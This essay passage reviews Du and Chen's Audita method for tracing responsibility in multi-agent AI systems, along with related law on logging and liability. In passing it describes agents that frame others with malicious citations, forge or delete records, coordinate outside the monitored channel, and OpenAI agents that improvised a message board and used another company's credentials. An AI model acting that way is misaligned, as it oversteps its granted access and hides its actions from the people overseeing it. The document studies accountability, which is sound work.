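2. It grades the remaining messages, and any required actions that agents failed to take, by their degree of responsibility.
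3. It replays the incident without each supposed cause, and discards those whose removal doesn't make the outcome sufficiently less likely.
4. It compares each agent's conduct with the duties registered for that agent.

The verdict has the four parts of a negligence claim: duty, breach, causation and harm. This example uses the bills with the wrong date but assumes that the customer's request had stated the right time zone. The harm is the same in every row.

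| Agent | Duty | Breach? | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Pass on the customer's requirements | Yes | 1 |
| A | Follow the specification | No | 1 |
| B | Use A's function as instructed | No | 1 |
| Reviewer | Run the tests before approving | Yes | 0 |

Audita classifies an agent as culpable only if the agent both breached a duty and was a cause of the outcome. Here, that agent is the planner. Audita can also mark A and B as having faithfully passed on someone else's mistake. A method that returns a single name cannot report that the reviewer broke a rule without affecting the outcome.

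However, the reviewer's score of zero depends on the assumption that the alternative was to run the tests and then approve. Audita usually tests a message by removing it, and without the reviewer's approval the software would not have gone out. The reviewer would then score 1 for causation, and Audita would classify it as culpable. This can happen because Du and Chen's formal definition requires a breach and a causal role, but doesn't require the breach to have caused the harm. Elsewhere they describe causation as whether the violation made a difference, so the definition seems looser than they intended.

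### What the theorems guarantee

Du and Chen prove several guarantees that hold even if some agents act maliciously.

Audita never finds an agent culpable if the agent's own signed messages complied with its duties. For example, a malicious agent could adopt the policy "if A sends me a message, issue a dangerous command and cite A". A's harmless message would then be a but-for cause of the command, and a replay would confirm this. Audita would still clear A, because A breached no duty.

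Audita can also identify the malicious agent that set A up. It compares that agent's conduct with a standard declared in advance and produces a certificate showing which departures from the standard made A a cause. Anyone can check the certificate by replay. A further theorem covers attempts to misuse the certificate, for example by blaming a harmless departure.

Deleting evidence can't fully clear an agent either. When messages are missing, Audita gives each agent's causal score as a range that covers everything those messages might have shown, and it names the agents that wrote them. If commands from two agents were each enough to cause an accident and one command disappears from the record, the other agent's score changes from 1/2 to a range of 1/2 to 1.

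The last theorem shows that no test based on the record alone can both clear every agent that did its duty and catch every agent whose wrong answer caused harm. An agent may follow every rule and still make an honest mistake. If the customer had never mentioned a time zone and the planner had guessed wrong, for example, the record might show no breach.

The main guarantee is less impressive than it sounds. As Du and Chen acknowledge, it holds by construction, because they define culpability to require a breach in the agent's own signed conduct. It also holds even if the registered duties are unreasonable.

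All the guarantees depend on three assumptions: investigators can replay the system exactly, agents influence one another only through the recorded channel, and nobody has stolen a signing key. When exact replay isn't possible, as with models that run on somebody else's servers, Audita uses repeated replays and confidence intervals instead. The other two assumptions are hardest to trust in serious incidents. OpenAI's agents, for example, improvised their own message board and used Hugging Face's credentials. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination in their simulations outside the recorded channel, Audita missed 15.7% of the responsibility, though it never assigned an agent too much responsibility in 1,200 incidents.

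Audita also depends on agents citing the right messages, but a language model may be unable to identify what influenced it. For example, the agents that rejected a planted sexist argument still changed their decisions to match it. If such an agent did not cite the planted message, Audita's backward search could miss the source.

### How it performed

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers, and a verifier. They injected faults modelled on common failures of such teams, then measured each method's *responsibility error*, the sum of the differences between the scores the method gave the agents and the correct scores.

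| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language model judge, reading the whole log | 0.589 |
| Replay with one step changed at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, given the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita, not given the answers | 0.159 |

Audita's lead over the Shapley value is modest. Each figure is an average over three sets of problems, and both methods' errors varied by 0.03 to 0.04 from set to set. When the teams ran on the weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the Shapley value was clearly better, with an error of 0.041 against Audita's 0.111. The judge in the table was Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, so a current model might also narrow that gap.

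Du and Chen report that 95–98% of the failures were joint, with both a solver and the aggregator responsible, but their counts for the three sets give 98% (56 of 57), 91% (43 of 47) and 95% (39 of 41). They conclude that blaming a single agent leaves out a cause nearly every time. But the figure depends heavily on how the aggregator's duty is defined. If its duty is to report the answer most solvers gave, a lone mistaken solver can spoil the result only when the aggregator breaks that duty, so almost every such failure will be joint.

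Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a benchmark for physical accidents that contains more than 1,000 incidents in a simulated factory. Audita's scores were exactly right for every type of incident. Two types had identical messages, but in one a lock stopped the second command from taking effect. A method that uses only the messages must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one.

The most worrying result is that the language model judges named a culprit every time in accidents that no agent caused, although their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. Audita blamed nobody in 300 of these accidents. In 74 other incidents, a worker was hurt during maintenance because a supervisor had failed to order a halt. When the supervisor was not on their list of candidates, the judges blamed an innocent agent in 67–100% of runs. An insurer that relied on such a judge could pay or refuse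 claims because of faults that never happened.

Forged messages did not change verdicts based on the signed record, but in an unsigned copy the same forgeries caused an innocent agent to be blamed in all 450 tests.

The record takes only 393 bytes per message, but the time needed to search for causes roughly doubles with each additional candidate. Searching 14 candidates took 62 seconds, and at that rate 30 would take about seven weeks. Audita also doesn't help much with existing logs. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can replay or verify, a reduced version identified the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41–51% for the judges.

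### Who sets the standard

Audita gets perfect scores on CulpaBench, but the benchmark's correct answers come from the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses. In both, an agent's score is its degree of responsibility if it breached a duty and zero otherwise. Du and Chen wrote separate code to calculate the answers, so the perfect scores are good evidence that their software works, but they are no evidence that this is the right way to assign responsibility.

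The Shapley value does worse partly because it measures something other than culpability as the benchmark defines it. If A, B and C had all breached a duty in the export-figure example, the benchmark's correct scores would be (1/2, 1/2, 1). An exact Shapley value gives (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), a total error of 1.0. Audita did slightly better without the answers to the mathematics problems for a similar reason. With the answers, it treats honest mistakes as breaches, but they are not culpable under the benchmark's definition.

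CulpaBench's mix of incidents also differs from that of real accidents. Du and Chen based it on 42 public records of robot accidents, of which 11 involved a single wrong command and 11 a missing safeguard. None had two causes that were each sufficient, and only one involved a chain of delegation. Yet each of these last two types counts for a fifth of a method's average in the main comparison.

The choice of duties matters even more. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty, culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. Suppose different companies run A, B and C and agree to split the customer's $12,000 loss among the agents at fault, in proportion to their degrees of responsibility. If A and B had a duty to verify their figures, C's company pays $6,000 and the other two pay $3,000 each. If A and B only had to quote their sources accurately, and did, C's company pays the full $12,000. If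 C also had no registered duty to check the figures, Audita would find no one culpable.

A company that writes its own agents' duties could therefore protect itself by writing very few. A court need not accept that, since it can ask what a reasonable company would have required. Audita can also apply a "reasonable-agent" standard, but somebody has to define it. Du and Chen call the verdict an input to legal judgement, not a division of liability.

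Writing duties down beforehand is still worthwhile. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that sufficiently detailed promises about how each agent will behave make it possible to locate a fault, even in a system whose behaviour changes with every request. It also warns that with many agents, a chain of responsibility may have no unique end.

### The European Union's logging rules

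Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months, as *Right to History* (2026) explains. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July, days before the first of them would have applied. Du and Chen are therefore out of date when they write that the Act already obliges companies to keep the kind of record Audita would improve.

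| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates, and the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists automatic logging among the postponed duties. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

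The July regulation moves machinery, including the factory robots that are Audita's main example, out of the AI Act's main rules. It obliges the Commission to add matching requirements to the EU's separate Machinery Regulation, and these must also apply by 2 August 2028.

Even then, the duty will cover only high-risk systems, which probably excludes most teams of agents that write software or reports. Article 12 also doesn't require signatures or citations, so a company could comply by keeping a log that its rivals would dispute. *Right to History* adds that the Article is written for a provider who controls the log, whereas someone running an agent on a home computer is provider, user and overseer at once.

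### One loss, several companies

In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that the emerging law on AI agents assumes a single agent with an identifiable developer and a person who authorised it. Suppose company X's agent picks an agent from company Y to help with a task, and Y's agent calls one from company Z. No person chose that combination, which causes trouble for three legal doctrines:

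- Product liability has rules for component parts, but they assume that somebody assembled a fixed set of parts. Here an agent chose the parts while it was running.
- An employer answers for what its employees do at work. Applying this to agents requires a principal who authorised the action, and the chain of authority may break between companies.
- Courts can hold several wrongdoers liable for one loss. To divide the fault, though, they need to know what passed between the agents at each handoff, and usually nobody has recorded it.

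California's law AB 316, in effect since January 2026, stops a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan notes that the law doesn't settle which of the three companies should pay.

Missing records may hurt the companies more than the victim. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that tort law already has joint and several liability, comparative fault and contribution between wrongdoers. Under joint and several liability, the customer could recover the full $12,000 from C's company, which could then claim contributions from the companies behind A and B. The customer would still have to prove that C's company was liable, but not its exact share. The companies would need evidence about the agents to settle their shares, and if one company were bankrupt, the others would have to cover its part.

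Reid and colleagues prepared a framework for the Australian government, though it is not government policy. They explain that each company can log its own agents, but nobody can join the logs to trace events across companies without a common system. They recommend that companies whose agents share an environment agree on verifiable identities and a tamper-evident log, with each company signing the record of its own agents' actions.

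On the open internet, no authority can make everyone adopt such a system. Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the job of maintaining the combined record to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. Srinivasan wants legislators to go further and require a log entry at every handoff and a standard identity that links each agent to its developer. She also asks them to decide how developers share liability, perhaps by presuming that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.

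The logging proposal is the easiest to support, because these records would help under any liability rule. In the TraceElephant tests, full records also made the faulty step noticeably easier to find. The presumption is more debatable, because a developer may have sold its coordinating agent to a customer who then connected it to unreliable agents against the developer's advice.

### The agent or its deployer

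Some people doubt that courts should care which agent erred. An agent can't pay damages, and punishing it would achieve little. The company that deployed it chose the agents, connected them, gave them their permissions and expected to profit. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) compares this to company law, which holds a firm liable as a single entity rather than its individual employees. On this view, a customer who gets a wrong bill shouldn't have to find out which of a company's 300 agents got the date wrong.

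Focusing on agents can also hide human decisions, such as the OpenAI staff's decision to let a run continue after they had found its message board. Audita can treat a human supervisor as a party, but its verdicts cover only those who sent messages or had a registered duty to act, so they may not cover a manager who decided to build a network without a reviewer.

Sometimes it may not be useful to attribute an outcome to an individual agent. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers an agent that absorbs a harmful strategy from thousands of others on a shared platform. In that case, the harm may not trace back to any one person's choices. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability in advance to roles such as the system's owner or the person who approved it, so that it doesn't depend entirely on finding a decisive actor afterwards. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) similarly recommends that builders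 and deployers state what human oversight exists and what it can realistically achieve.

Agent-level attribution matters because someone still has to fix the system and divide the cost of the loss. *Distributional AGI Safety* itself says it would be important to identify every agent responsible for a harmful behaviour. In Du and Chen's simulations, a single repair guided by Audita's verdict prevented 2.4 times as much harm as a random one. Random repair is a weak baseline, but a deployer that pays for a loss without finding its source will probably have to pay for similar losses later.

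*Acting with AI* proposes a compromise in which courts would examine the exchanges between a person and an AI system to find where the system departed from what the person had authorised, without tracing every cause inside the system. Such a departure should be much easier to prove than a full causal history. The approach helps less when two companies' agents have dealt only with each other.

When one company runs the whole network, making it liable to the victim is the better rule. The victim gets paid sooner, and the cost falls on the party best able to change the system. The company would still need agent-level evidence, because to recover the damages from a supplier whose agent was faulty, it would have to prove the fault.

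The rule that the deployer pays is harder to apply when nobody chose the whole network. If three companies' agents meet in an online marketplace, each company deployed only its own, so the rule doesn't determine which company pays. The companies need either an agreed rule for sharing losses or a record good enough to show what each agent did.
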